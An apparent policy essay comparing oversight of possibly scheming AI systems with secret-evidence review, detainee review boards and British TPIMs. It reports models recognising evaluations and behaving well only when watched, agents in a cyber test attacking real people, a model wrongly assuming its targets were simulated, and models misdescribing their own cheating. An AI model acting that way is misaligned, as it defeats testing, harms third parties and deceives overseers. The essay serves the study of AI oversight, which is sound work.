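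The 96% figure does not mean that the model was scheming in those runs, or even that it concluded it was in a test. A system can suspect a test and behave as it would anywhere else, though some evidence suggests that the suspicion can affect its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity, which connected awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

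A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a 10% chance of being a schemer. A schemer recognises any given test 90% of the time and behaves well when it does, but otherwise gives itself away. A harmless model always behaves well. After one clean test, the chance that the model is a schemer is:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) ≈ 9.1%

Twenty clean tests would lower the chance that the system is scheming to 1.3% if a schemer had to recognise each test separately. If the same clue reveals all twenty as tests, the chance stays at 9.1%. American judges face a similar problem when several intelligence reports come from one informant.

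### Evidence that only a cleared reviewer sees

METR's reviewers resemble the security-cleared lawyers at Guantánamo, who read secret evidence that they are not allowed to discuss with their clients. The comparison is this report's own, as are the later ones with the Periodic Review Board (PRB) and TPIMs.

Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Anthropic also gave METR (2026) nonpublic evidence for a review in March 2026. It removed much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that this information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that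 Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

An outside reader therefore learns the conclusion but cannot check much of the reasoning, like a suspect who receives the open judgment but not the closed one. The reviewers also depend on the material they are given. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could find weaknesses in its argument but could easily miss evidence the company had left out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes letting assessors test a company's monitoring and examine samples of the behaviour it flags.

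The strongest objection to comparing METR with a cleared lawyer is that METR does not represent the party under suspicion. A cleared lawyer tries to show that the government has exaggerated a danger, while METR checks whether a company has understated one. Anthropic also withholds evidence from the public, who would bear the risk, whereas at Guantánamo the government withholds it from the detainee. METR's role is closer to that of Lord Carlile, who read the secret files on Britain's foreign detainees and reported on them to the public.

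The agent in Alexander and Simon's proposal is a better match for a British special advocate. The agent could not question a system that was switched off, so it might miss an innocent explanation that only the system could supply. Alexander and Simon suggest that the system might take part in the hearing through a virtual space, which would avoid this problem if reviewers could run the system safely.

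### Reviewing whether the danger continues

Alexander and Simon want reviews at set intervals, and suggest basing them on prison review boards and the ethics boards used in psychiatric commitment. The PRB at Guantánamo is another possible template, because it judges whether detainees are still dangerous. Anthropic's risk reports also reassess danger, although the set of AI models they cover changes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second report, says that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

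A reviewer of an AI system suspected of scheming would face the same difficulty as the board that heard Uthman's case, because the system's good behaviour might be part of the scheming.

Asking the system may not help much either. Alexander and Simon propose that AI persons promise to report any dangerous goals they detect in themselves. But when AISI asked current models about cheating in its cybersecurity tests, the models described their own behaviour as wrong less than half the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Future systems might be more reliable, but a reviewer would need evidence beyond their answers to know that.

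The main objection to the comparison is that a suspended system does not change. A detainee may grow old, fall ill or give up his former beliefs, so a board that refused to release him five years ago has a reason to look again. A system with its data frozen would be just as dangerous when restarted, unless the world around it had changed. A review would be useful only if researchers had since found new evidence or developed better tests or defences.

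Someone would therefore have to keep studying the system. Otherwise, reviewers would see the same file each time and probably reach the same answer. Alexander and Simon accept that suspension is equivalent to deletion if it becomes permanent, so their distinction between the two switches depends on whether someone does this research. Even a favourable review may not lead to release, as Duran's case shows.

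### Restrictions short of confinement

AISI has used restrictions comparable to a TPIM on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Agents acted against real people outside the test during one of its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then resumed most of its testing around the end of September with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

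Both arrangements are meant to remove the most serious opportunities for harm while leaving other activity possible. Alexander and Simon make a similar legal argument for using the least restrictive measure that would protect the public. They suggest that a quarantined system might sometimes continue to run in a virtual world of its choice, if the risk of escape were low enough.

However, Britain prefers a TPIM to detention partly because it harms the suspect less, whereas AISI was restoring useful tests, and nothing in its account suggests that it wanted to spare the agents. If AI systems have no welfare, partial restrictions are only a practical compromise. If they do have welfare, it is hard to say which restrictions are mild. The British judges in *JJ* and *AP* could compare a suspect's life under a control order with an ordinary life, or with his life before the order, but there is no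 such baseline for an AI system that has always run under restrictions.

### Moral status, copying and inspection

Wrongful detention clearly harms a human being, but the moral status of AI systems is unsettled. MINT Research's *AI Welfare* cites estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 and a 50% chance by 2050. Developers can also copy an AI system, so confining one copy does not confine the others, but investigators can use copies to replay events and study what went wrong, which no court can do with a human suspect. After the AISI incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the model in simulated versions of the test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that this would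 harm real people. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity and retrain it, which Alexander and Simon compare to compulsory psychiatric treatment and would put under the strictest court scrutiny. Successful retraining could remove the reason for confinement, but to know that it had worked, the developer would need tests that a scheming model could not recognise.
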